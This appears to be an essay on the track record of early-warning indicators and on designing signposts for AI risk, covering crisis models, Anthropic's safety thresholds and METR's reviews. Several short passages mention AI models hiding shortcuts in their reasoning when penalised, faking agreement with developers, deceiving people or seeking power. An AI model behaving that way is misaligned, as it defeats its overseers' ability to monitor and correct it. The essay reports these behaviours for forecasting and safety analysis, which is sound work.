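In May 2025, about a week before activating the required safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights. In February 2026, it dropped a promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready.

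The threshold for faster AI research has changed too. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set it at two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, within a single year. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. The new threshold is probably higher, because the fastest rate cannot be slower than the average, but the two versions also measure progress differently.

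Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A threshold of exactly 2 is of little use when reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, because the company can defend saying that it has or has not crossed the threshold.

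METR (2026) had already reviewed the February 2026 risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claims about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thought the threshold had been crossed by the time the reports came out. The reports appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July and four days before Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

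## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main lists. Each uses its own time horizon and definition of a crisis, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Case | What it predicted | Grade of evidence | Hit rate | False share of alarms | Timing or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals method, 1995–97 | Currency crisis within 24 months | Out-of-sample | 25% of pre-crisis months | 63% | Gave Thailand, where the crisis began, a low risk |
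| IMF's in-house models, from 1999 | Currency crisis within 24 months | Real-time | Not published; caught Turkey, missed Argentina | About 80% | No exact date claimed |
| Deutsche Bank's Alarm Clock | 10% currency fall within a month | Real-time | 33% (2 of 6) | 96% (46 of 48) | Seldom the right month |
| BIS credit gap | Banking crisis within three years | In-sample | 80% | About 50%, by the BIS's rule of thumb | Often five to seven years early |
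| BIS table of March 2018 | Banking crisis within three years | Real-time | No crises to catch | 100% (9 of 9) | No crisis by the end of 2025 |
| Roubini's twelve steps | Financial meltdown in twelve stages | Real-time, one crisis | 1 of 1 | Not measurable | Outcome right, order mostly wrong |
| Yield curve since 1986 | Recession | Real-time | 4 of 4, counting 2020 | 20% (1 of 5) | Failed after the 2022 inversion |
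| Sahm rule since 2019 | Recession already under way | Real-time | 1 of 1 | 50% (1 of 2) | In 2020, after the recession had ended |
| Doubling of a US industry's share prices | Crash within two years | In-sample | Not calculated | 48% (19 of 40) | Prices rose six more months on average |
| KGB's RYaN signs | American nuclear attack | Real-time | No attack to catch | Any alarm would have been false | No attack |
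| American alerts over Ukraine | Russian invasion | Real-time | 1 of 1 | 50% (1 of 2), with a three-month horizon | Right to within about a week |
| Task Force model, 1995–2004 | Instability two years later | Partly out-of-sample | 86% | 93% | Right countries, usually the wrong year |
| Early Warning Project's top 30 | Mass killing within two years | Out-of-sample | About two thirds | About 93% (estimate) | Ranks countries only |
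| AI 2027 | Superintelligence within 2027 | Real-time, unfinished | Not yet known | Not yet known | About 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 |

Most of these lists gave more false alarms than correct ones, but a list can be informative even when most of its alarms are false. An alarm multiplied the odds of the event by about 1.7 for the signals method, 2.6 for the Alarm Clock, 3.7 for the Early Warning Project, 4 for the credit gap, 4.5 for the Task Force model and nearly 7 for the doubling of an American industry's share prices. The lists with the largest shares of false alarms mostly covered the rarest events, for which even an informative alarm is usually wrong.

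The lists were generally better at identifying which places were vulnerable than at predicting when a crisis would happen. The one alert that came within days of the event, over Ukraine in February 2022, drew on intercepted communications and human sources as well as visible signs.

### How a worthless indicator gets a perfect record

Suppose a researcher tests 40 worthless indicators against six past crises. Each indicator is in alarm half the time, whether or not a crisis is coming. The chance that a particular one was in alarm before all six crises is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance that none of the 40 did this is (63/64)⁴⁰, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one was in alarm before every crisis. The chance that at least one was in alarm before five or more of the six is 99%.

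The winning indicator would also pass the usual test for noise. Its hit rate is 100% and its false-alarm rate is 50%, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.50. Only four of the 15 indicators in the original 1998 study of currency crises had a better ratio. That study covered 76 crises, so a good ratio was much less likely to be luck. Yet the ratio for share prices, one of the four, rose from 0.47 to 1.59 when Berg and Pattillo recalculated it for 23 emerging economies.

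With 12 past crises instead of six, the chance that at least one of the 40 indicators has a perfect record by luck falls to about 1%. But researchers can vary the threshold, the horizon and the definition of a crisis. If they tried five versions of each indicator on six crises, and all 200 versions behaved independently, the chance would rise to 96%. Versions of the same indicator overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above the 47% for one version of each.

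People who build these models know about the problem. At the IMF forum in 2001, Peter Garber said he distrusted the variables his own bank's model used to represent crises spreading between countries. He saw them "almost as a way of forcing a better fit", because crises spread differently each time. Eduardo Borensztein gave the example of Brazil's 1999 crisis, which almost everyone expected to spread through Latin America, but very little happened. He thought the only answer to the charge of data mining was to test a model on data outside its sample.

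### Studying only the systems that collapsed

A researcher can also go wrong by choosing cases because they ended in a crisis. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a mistake in a California criminal trial. An expert witness had calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. Such a small chance does not show that a person who matches is probably guilty, because a large population may contain other people who match.

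Boettiger and Hastings study sudden collapses in nature, such as the loss of a coral reef. According to a popular theory, a system slowly approaching a tipping point shows two warning signs. Its fluctuations become larger, and each reading becomes more like the one before. Researchers had often tested the theory on historical records of systems that did collapse.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population under constant conditions to see what such tests would find if the theory did not apply. Births and deaths were random, and the population died out if it fell below a critical size. In 266 runs it collapsed by chance, with nothing pushing it towards a tipping point. They examined only the period before each collapse, as a historian would, and measured whether the two signs were increasing. Rising trends were more common in these runs than in the simulations as a whole.

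The population tends to return to its normal size, so it collapses by chance only if a run of bad luck carries it quickly to the critical size. That run makes the fluctuations larger and successive readings more alike.

Boettiger and Hastings do not count the signs as correct, even though every one of those populations collapsed, because each was still more likely to recover at the time of the forecast. A forecaster who raised an alarm at every such dip would usually be wrong. Boettiger and Hastings also tried a method that looks for the specific pattern of an approaching tipping point. It gave no false positives in the 266 runs, but they did not consider it immune to the problem.

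Later work found further limits to the signs. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show them without any sudden change. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that even simple ecological models can collapse with no sign. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found that the signs were of little use on records from real lakes.

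Biologists can avoid the fallacy by running an experiment many times and counting every outcome, but economists and historians cannot rerun a crisis. They have to count the cases that did not become crises, as the study of American industries did with the 19 share-price doublings that did not end in a crash.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

The same selection affects which forecasters become famous. Suppose 200 commentators each predict crashes in two different years, and each prediction has a 10% chance of being right by luck. About 20 will be right the first time, and about two will be right both times. Journalists will interview those two, and readers will seldom hear about the other 198.

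Failed lists also leave fewer records. The public knows about Operation RYaN largely because a spy described it and the collapse of East Germany opened the state's archives. Other intelligence services have presumably kept lists for attacks that never came, but outsiders can't count them. Published indexes and weather warnings are easier to score because their failures remain on record.

Retrospective tests of old models have a similar weakness. *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013) reports one of the stricter tests. It takes an equation for currency crises that Bussière and Mulder published in 1999 and applies it, with its original weights, to 19 emerging economies at the end of 2008. The equation uses only overvaluation, the current account and short-term debt relative to reserves. The rank correlation between predicted and actual pressure was 0.42, somewhat below the signals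 method's 0.54 in 1997. The equation ranked Russia 16th, but Russia was the second-worst hit.

Bussière's test is better evidence than most claims to have explained 2008, because he did not adjust the weights. But he decided to run it after the crisis, on his own equation, and an economist whose old equation had failed would have had less reason to publish the result. Evidence is weaker still when the model itself was built after the event, as in Lo Duca and Peltonen's *Macro-financial vulnerabilities and future financial stress* (2013), which reports that their model would have given a warning for the United States in the second quarter of 2006.

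A list's reputation also depends on the period in which it is tested. *Banking crises and recessions*, published by the Bank of England, describes a model fitted to the years 1981–2005. In that period, up to three quarters of the model's recession alarms and up to 90% of its banking crisis alarms were false. The model did substantially better after 2005, partly because those years had so many crises.

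### Warnings that change the outcome

When people believe a warning and act on it, they can prevent the crisis it predicts, which makes the warning look wrong. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of the ozone layer. Scientists warned in the 1980s that damage to it would cause skin cancers. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible, and a critic later cited the warning as an exaggerated prediction of a disaster that never came.

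This defence is available to anyone whose alarm has failed, so it is useful to estimate how often it would be true. Let *p* be the chance of a crisis after an alarm if nobody acts, and let *q* be the share of those crises that action would prevent. If somebody acts and no crisis follows, then

chance that action prevented a crisis = *pq* / (1 − *p* + *pq*)

Suppose that action prevents half of all crises. If no crisis follows an alarm from the signals method, which implies a 37% chance of crisis, there is about a 23% chance that action prevented one. For the Task Force model, with a 7% chance of crisis after an alarm, the chance that action prevented one is only 4%. For a warning that rests on well-understood chemistry and is 95% likely to be right, it is 90%. These figures are rough because the historical crisis rates already include some crises that governments averted. Still, the claim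 that action prevented a crisis is much more believable for the ozone layer than for most of the lists in the table.

Bussière suggests looking at the whole record instead of single cases. If governments successfully act on a model's warnings, crises should become rarer, and the model should fail to explain those that still occur. The indicators should also improve. Emerging economies built up large reserves in the 2000s, which fits this pattern. But reserves can rise for other reasons, such as a government holding down its exchange rate to help exporters. Bussière did not test his explanation systematically.

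For a single case, the most useful evidence is whether the authorities acted before the danger passed, and whether similar countries that did not act had a crisis. The Federal Reserve's rate cut after the Sahm rule's alarm came too late to meet the first criterion.

A warning can also cause a crisis if investors read it and sell. Bussière expects the model would then predict much better. The levels that trigger a crisis might also shift, for example to relatively lower reserves. Fearing this effect, officials planning the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, said they would decide case by case whether to publish its warnings.

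The danger of causing a panic is probably greater for an official statement than for a model's output. Garber said that big trades were prompted by "a very convincing story and not by a machine", and that his bank's risk managers treated the Alarm Clock as one piece of evidence among several. If the IMF announced that a country was near collapse, investors would have such a story. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) describes an Early Warning Exercise whose results the IMF keeps confidential, partly so that officials can speak frankly. Confidentiality reduces the risk of a panic, but it prevents outsiders from checking how often the warnings were right.

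Neither effect can be strong if nobody acts on the warnings. Bussière points out that governments often ignore the models because the measures that avert a crisis cost money and lose votes right away. In his earlier work with Mulder, elections and unstable governments helped explain how currency crises developed.

### What false alarms cost

If a crisis follows a share *p* of alarms and the response would prevent all the damage, responding to every alarm is worthwhile, despite the false ones, when the damage from a crisis is more than 1/*p* times the cost of a response. This threshold is about 3 for the signals method, 5 for the IMF's in-house models, 14 for the Task Force model and 24 for the Alarm Clock. If the response prevents only half the damage, the thresholds double. Sending a few experts to look more closely at a country costs little enough to meet them easily.

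Researchers have built policymakers' preferences between missed crises and false alarms into their scores. Alessi and Detken, who studied booms and busts in asset prices, ranked indicators by how useful they would be to a policymaker with a given preference. Their best indicators, which included measures of global liquidity, were useful only if the policymaker did not mind one error much more than the other. A policymaker who cares almost entirely about missed crises would do better to ignore the indicators and assume that a crisis is always coming.

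*Comparing the Performance of Logit and Probit Early Warning Systems* (Comelli, 2016) recommends a definition of currency crisis that identifies more episodes, even at the risk of false alarms. Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises* presents this as advice to flag more crises. But a wider definition can turn an existing false alarm into a hit by counting a milder episode as a crisis, whereas a lower warning threshold adds new alarms.

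A false alarm can also make the next warning less effective. The best evidence comes from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and some areas have had far more false ones than others. Simmons and Sutter compared these areas in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using casualty records from 1986 onwards. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they found that tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false. The newspaper also reports that forecasters have since begun to miss more storms, and that this change may be saving lives.

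Other hazards have produced similar reports. In Carnation, Washington, which has a siren for dam failures, a resident told Nautilus that after many false alarms she would wait and check before leaving. *Behavioral Fatigue* cites reports of people staying put after repeated evacuations for wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. Some of them may have stayed because evacuating is exhausting, so a fall in compliance does not prove that they have stopped believing the warnings.

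People do not always resent a false alarm. Observers later judged the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although no major eruption followed. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms against catastrophic loss* contrasts this with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn of eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand. It argues that trust falls most when people read an alert as a definite prediction. A fire-danger rating loses less trust on a day without fires because it only describes the risk. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that people often mistake a near miss for a false alarm, and that being open about the reasons for a warning may help correct this.

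This evidence applies only partly to financial and military warnings. A family has minutes to respond to a tornado warning and cannot check the radar data, while a finance ministry has months and its own staff to check a warning. But officials also learn from false alarms. Israel's costly precautions in the spring of 1973 strengthened the standing of the analyst who had called them unnecessary, and that autumn he wrongly judged war unlikely.

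### Where the cases differ

The number of past cases largely determines how much a test can show. Suppose a good indicator catches 80% of crises and a worthless one catches half. With six crises, the good indicator has a 66% chance of catching at least five, and the worthless one an 11% chance. With 24 crises, the chances of catching at least 17 are 91% and 3%. Researchers who study state failure and share-price booms have enough cases for such a test. Those who study American recessions have barely enough, and there are no past cases of superintelligent AI.

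Older data can mislead if the world has changed. The Bank of England's researchers found signs that some of their model's coefficients shifted after 2005, possibly because closer trade and financial links spread crises more easily. Stronger bank regulation may also have made the BIS's thresholds out of date. The Task Force model became less accurate too, so although forecasters of state failure have many cases, the older ones are less useful.

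The causes also behave differently. Poverty and debt build up slowly, and nobody arranges them to mislead an observer. An army preparing an attack gives signs over weeks, which could make the timing clearer, but its commanders can fake or hide those signs, as Egypt's did in 1973. Financial markets fall in between, since investors do not try to deceive forecasters but do change their behaviour once a signal becomes well known.

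Some lists use measured thresholds and others rely on judgement, and neither kind has clearly done better. Borensztein argued that mechanical models avoid the favourable impressions that analysts form of successful countries. Carmen Reinhart called "this time it's different" probably the four most expensive words in history. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008) reviews evidence that biases can affect both the analyst who writes a warning and the official who judges it. In 2024, however, Sahm's doubts about her own rule proved more accurate than its threshold.

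Bussière considers the usual comparison unfair to models, because researchers can easily score them while few people score experts' judgements. That is a good reason not to prefer an expert just because the expert's false-alarm rate is unpublished. A model's errors can also help show what it leaves out. His equation greatly underestimated the pressure on Malaysia in 2008, which suggests that it omitted a cause, perhaps the spread of the crisis from other countries. An expert who never stated a threshold can explain the same surprise without admitting an error.

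## How to design signposts for AI

Most of the work on a signpost has to be done before the event, when its author decides what to watch, how much weight to give each possible result, and how somebody would respond. Planners have worked on these decisions since the early 1990s, mostly for armies and flood defences, and their methods do not need a long record of past crises.

### Signposts as part of a plan

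*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. The planner starts from the assumptions behind an existing plan and identifies those that could fail in the period it covers. For each of these, the planner names signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how likely the assumption is to fail. The planner also chooses *shaping actions*, which are meant to control whether the assumption fails, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

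The Army tried the method on its plans for the next 30 years. One assumption was that American long-range weapons would remain effective. Signs of trouble were easy to name because countries demonstrate a new technology before they deploy it, and the usual delay gives a rough estimate of when deployment will follow. The assumption that the Army would keep its leading role in global stability was much harder to monitor. United Nations troops might step into a conflict instead of American ones, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven such cases in a row would leave doubt about whether the Army had lost that role. They suggested collecting instances for and against the assumption and judging when the evidence had become clear.

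AI has both kinds of warning sign. An AI system breaking into a test network is a clear event, like a weapons demonstration, but a gradual loss of human control over institutions would be as hard to pin down as the Army's changing role.

Dewar and colleagues cite a success story about the oil company Shell from a book on strategic planning by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit imports from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined a Soviet opening to the West and listed people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Books on strategic planning tend to include the cases that worked, so the story is weak evidence of how often the method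 succeeds.

Water managers have added a deadline to the method. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, estimate when the current defences will stop being good enough and subtract the time needed to study, prepare and build the next ones. The result is the last date for officials to decide, and a useful signal has to arrive before it. They also distinguish signs of a changing environment, such as a rising sea, from signs of declining performance, such as flood damage. Environmental signs often come earlier, but damage is more convincing to decision-makers. For AI, test scores are roughly equivalent to the sea level, and actual harm is roughly equivalent to flood damage.

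### Choosing a sign by its likelihood ratio

A sign is informative if it is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a fast world, in which AI soon automates most AI research, and 70% to a slow one. If a sign has a 60% chance of appearing by a set date in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow world, its likelihood ratio is 2. Seeing it by that date doubles the odds of the fast world from 30:70 to 60:70, which raises the forecaster's probability for that world to about 46%.

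A forecaster who would become more confident in the fast world if the sign appeared has to become less confident if the date passes without it. The chance of no sign is 40% in the fast world and 70% in the slow one, so not seeing it by the date lowers the forecaster's belief in the fast world from 30% to about 20%.

The table compares this sign with two others. The last column is the average size of the change in belief across the cases where the sign appears and where it does not.

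| Sign | Chance in fast world | Chance in slow world | Belief if it appears | Belief if it does not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately telling | 60% | 30% | 46% | 20% | 12.6 points |
| Expected in both worlds | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% | 4.2 points |
| Decisive but rare | 2% | 0.1% | 90% | 29.6% | 0.8 points |

The rare sign has a likelihood ratio of 20 but would almost never appear, so a forecaster would learn little on average from watching for it. A sign expected in both worlds is mainly useful if it fails to appear. High scores on FrontierMath were close to this kind of sign, because Newman's slow scenario also included them.

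For AI, the percentages have to come from judgement. If the true chance of seeing the first sign were 50% when the belief is right and 40% when it is wrong, seeing it should raise the belief only to 35%. Several people should therefore write down their estimates separately before the date, and a conclusion that depends on one person's numbers deserves little weight.

Counting two signs with the same cause as separate evidence is a common source of overconfidence. If two signs each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are independent within each world, seeing both raises the belief from 30% to 63%. But suppose both are test scores that jump whenever a company releases a larger model. Once one score has jumped, the other nearly always follows in either world, so the belief should stay near 46%, where the first sign put it. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the second sign is in each world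 *given that the first has appeared*. If those probabilities are 80% and 70%, the two signs together raise the belief to just under 50%.

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, warn that signposts that depend on each other can give an "illusory sense of confirmation". They recommend using the fewest that cover every important uncertainty, though an extra one may help detect a situation that none of the hypotheses explains. They also point out that some signs are informative only in combination. For example, a model that could help someone build a weapon is more dangerous if its developer has published its *weights*, the numbers needed to run it.

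### Which answers would change forecasters' minds

Surveys often ask experts when they expect AI to reach some milestone, but Cremer and Whittlestone note that the answers do not show what would change the experts' minds. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to find out what would.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Participants then named plausible earlier events that would substantially change their estimates. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such events that shows the probability of extinction if each one happens and if it does not.

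The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their view of the risk of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*. Like the last column of the table above, this measure weights each change of mind by its probability. They expressed it as a percentage of the maximum, which is roughly the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

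They compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The table gives the top five of each.

| Question from the interviews | Value of information | Question from a platform | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or movement | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
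| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a brain | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platform, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

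The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, whether or not the answers bear on extinction. Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty, so no single event on the list would come close to settling the argument.

The study's main weakness is that it measures how much eight people expect to change their minds. They may explain an event away when it happens, as many of the experts in Tetlock's research did with their own failed predictions. The event may also be a poor predictor of extinction, even if it frightens them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their views as they said they would.

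The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical about the risk, tended to value questions about concrete harm. The experts, who were more worried, preferred questions about advanced abilities and whether developers had successfully aligned AI with human intentions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found a similar split between a concerned group and a sceptical one. Near-term economic effects and progress in many abilities gave neither group a strong reason to change its view. Most published AI signposts measure these things. They can still show whether progress is fast or slow, but a list meant to settle an argument about danger needs signs that both sides have agreed in advance to find persuasive.

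### What to fix in advance

The earlier lists show what goes wrong when an author leaves one of these decisions until later:

- **Wording.** A reader cannot tell whether a cheaper price for AI is good or bad news on the Brookings list.
- **Data source.** Governments revise their statistics, so an alarm may appear or vanish after the event.
- **Threshold.** KGB officers had to decide for themselves how many parked cars were unusual.
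- **Date.** A warning of a crash with no deadline can never be false.
- **Judge.** AI companies decide whether their own models have crossed their own thresholds.
- **What would count against the hypothesis.** The Stasi proposed treating even normal behaviour by Western spies as a sign of attack.
- **Action.** Without one, a crossing may change nothing.

McCaslin and colleagues show how exactly a signpost can be worded. Their question about people losing power to AI has the answer "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do one of five things. These include preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election and restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months. The thresholds may be arbitrary, but a judge in 2030 could apply them without asking for clarification.

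A precisely worded question can still measure the wrong thing. Another of their questions asks whether developers will have to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of more than $5 million. The answer would be "no" even if an AI tried to seize control, as long as its developer could switch it off for free.

*If-then commitments* specify what to do when a warning sign appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has a certain ability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. One example is about a malicious person who has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. The commitment takes effect if a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic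 weapon. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can agree on such a rule. Those who expect danger soon expect the rule to bring safeguards soon, while the others expect it to require little beyond the tests.

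The difficult part is testing whether a model has a dangerous ability. The ideal test would ask novices to build a real weapon, half of them with the AI's help, but nobody can run such a test. Researchers can substitute a harmless task with similar difficulties, but these trials are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 were much easier, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from having the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

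The threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, then

notice = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / threshold)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can finish tasks of a certain length, and the safeguards take a year to build. At METR's latest doubling time, a threshold at half the dangerous length gives 3.5 months of notice. A full year of notice requires a threshold at about one eleventh of that length. At METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling, one third would have been enough, so a threshold set when progress was slower can later give too little notice. A lower threshold also means more false alarms, so limited first responses, such as closer testing, make more sense than an immediate halt.

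### Problems particular to AI

No AI catastrophe has happened on the scale that these lists are meant to predict, so nobody can calculate a hit rate. The forecasting platform Metaculus now hosts McCaslin and colleagues' question about extinction, and its *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives 2100 as the end date for the series. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes to score forecasters in the meantime partly on how well they predict one another's judgements. This rewards them for understanding the range of informed opinion, but a group can agree and be wrong. Scoring the same forecasters on AI questions that resolve within a year or two is also useful, though skill on those may not carry over to catastrophes.

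Tests also stop distinguishing between new models once nearly all of them pass. Scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect in 14 months. An author can reduce this problem by choosing a measure with no upper limit, such as task length, or by naming a harder replacement test at the start. Frequent checks also help, because an annual check could miss the whole rise.

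Some of the best evidence is inside companies, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR found there. A signpost that depends on such data should name an outside body with a right to see it. If the company refuses access, the judge should record that the data was unavailable, because recording "no sign" would reward secrecy.

Finally, a measure loses its meaning once developers train a model to do well on it. For example, if a developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to hide them instead of avoiding them. Even without deliberate training, a model may have memorised a test's answers from the web, so test designers try to keep questions and solutions private. Dewar and colleagues similarly advised planners to prefer signs that are hard for enemies to fake.

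### From a vague sign to a scorable one

The signpost "AI speeds up AI research" doesn't specify whose research, compared with what, by how much or by when. A version with a threshold and a date would be "by the end of 2027, progress at a leading company will be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed". But METR's estimates for Anthropic fell both above and below 2, so two honest judges could disagree about whether it had come true. More hiring or computing power could also produce the same increase.

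A controlled test avoids much of this trouble. Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method is a good starting point, but it posed only one research problem, and the newer models already knew the method humans had devised. A better signpost could apply the same idea to more problems and keep the answers secret. Its hypothesis would be that by the end of 2029, AI can do the work of nearly all the human researchers at a leading AI company.

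| Part | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| Wording | An AI model, working without human help, invents training methods for ten research problems and achieves a median of at least 80% of the gain from the best human methods |
| Data source | An outside research group runs the test every three months on the leading companies' best models, including unreleased ones. The human methods stay secret until the last test, every model has the same computing budget, and only its first attempt counts |
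| Threshold | 80% or more is a sign of the fast world |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Three researchers with no financial interest in an AI company, named at the start, who publish their reasons |
| What counts against | No model has reached 30% by the date |
| Action | If a model reaches 80%, its developer gives it no unsupervised research work until outsiders have tested how the company monitors it |

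A result between 30% and 80% is deliberately inconclusive, so a small measurement error cannot turn a sign into a counter-sign. Suppose a forecaster who starts with a 30% belief in the hypothesis assigns these chances in advance:

| Best result by the date | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Between 30% and 80% | 35% | 40% | 27% |
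| Below 30% | 15% | 50% | 11% |

A critic who disagrees can now dispute a particular number, and the result will count against one of them.

The test gives up relevance because it measures only whether AI can invent methods alone. Much of the gain that Anthropic's staff described came from AI helping people try out their own ideas, so research could speed up a great deal while every model failed this test. Raso and colleagues describe the same trade-off for rivers. An engineer may want to know the size of a once-a-century flood, but such floods are too rare to measure well, so a planner can track smaller floods over 30 years and accept a less direct answer. A second signpost on the overall pace of progress would capture some of what the test misses. The forecaster would have to estimate the second signpost's chances given the result of the first, since a better model could improve the results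 on both.

### The case against relying on signposts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign will settle in time whether human-level AI is close. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He expected every sign of human-level AI to be like the smoke, with some people always able to argue that it meant little.

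He argues from history that even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. These cases are famous because they were surprising, so a fair test would also count the technologies that arrived when their developers expected.

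Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Only two gave answers, both hesitant. Asking this question is a good way to write signposts, because each answer is a dated prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms seldom work as Yudkowsky described. In a video that repeated the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing, people in a group stayed in their seats. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. On this view, a signpost is useful even if it convinces only some people, because it adds to the evidence.

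By late 2026 each of them was partly right. Most American adults thought AI was moving too quickly, and companies had added safeguards after declaring that models had crossed their thresholds, which fits Grace's account. But the evidence on whether AI was speeding up research was still open to dispute, and none of the declared crossings had stopped a release.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right time for alarm has already passed. It imagines commitments that somebody might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done all or nearly all the things on its list, so companies should pause. The argument is open to hindsight selection, since its author chose the 2020 thresholds after seeing which ones models had crossed.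 It would be stronger if it quoted thresholds published in 2020. But the underlying worry is reasonable, because people may keep moving a threshold as AI approaches it.

A sign can also be clear but come too late. Dewar and colleagues saw this problem in the assumption that American weapons would stay effective, because the first clear sign of failure might be a battle. They cited the anti-tank weapons that surprised Israel in 1973 and concluded that the Army should take some hedging action immediately. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards that take a long time to build. The Carnegie Endowment notes that strong security for model weights would help against many dangers, possibly including some nobody has thought of yet. A company that needs two years to secure its weights and expects at most one year of warning has to start before any signpost appears.
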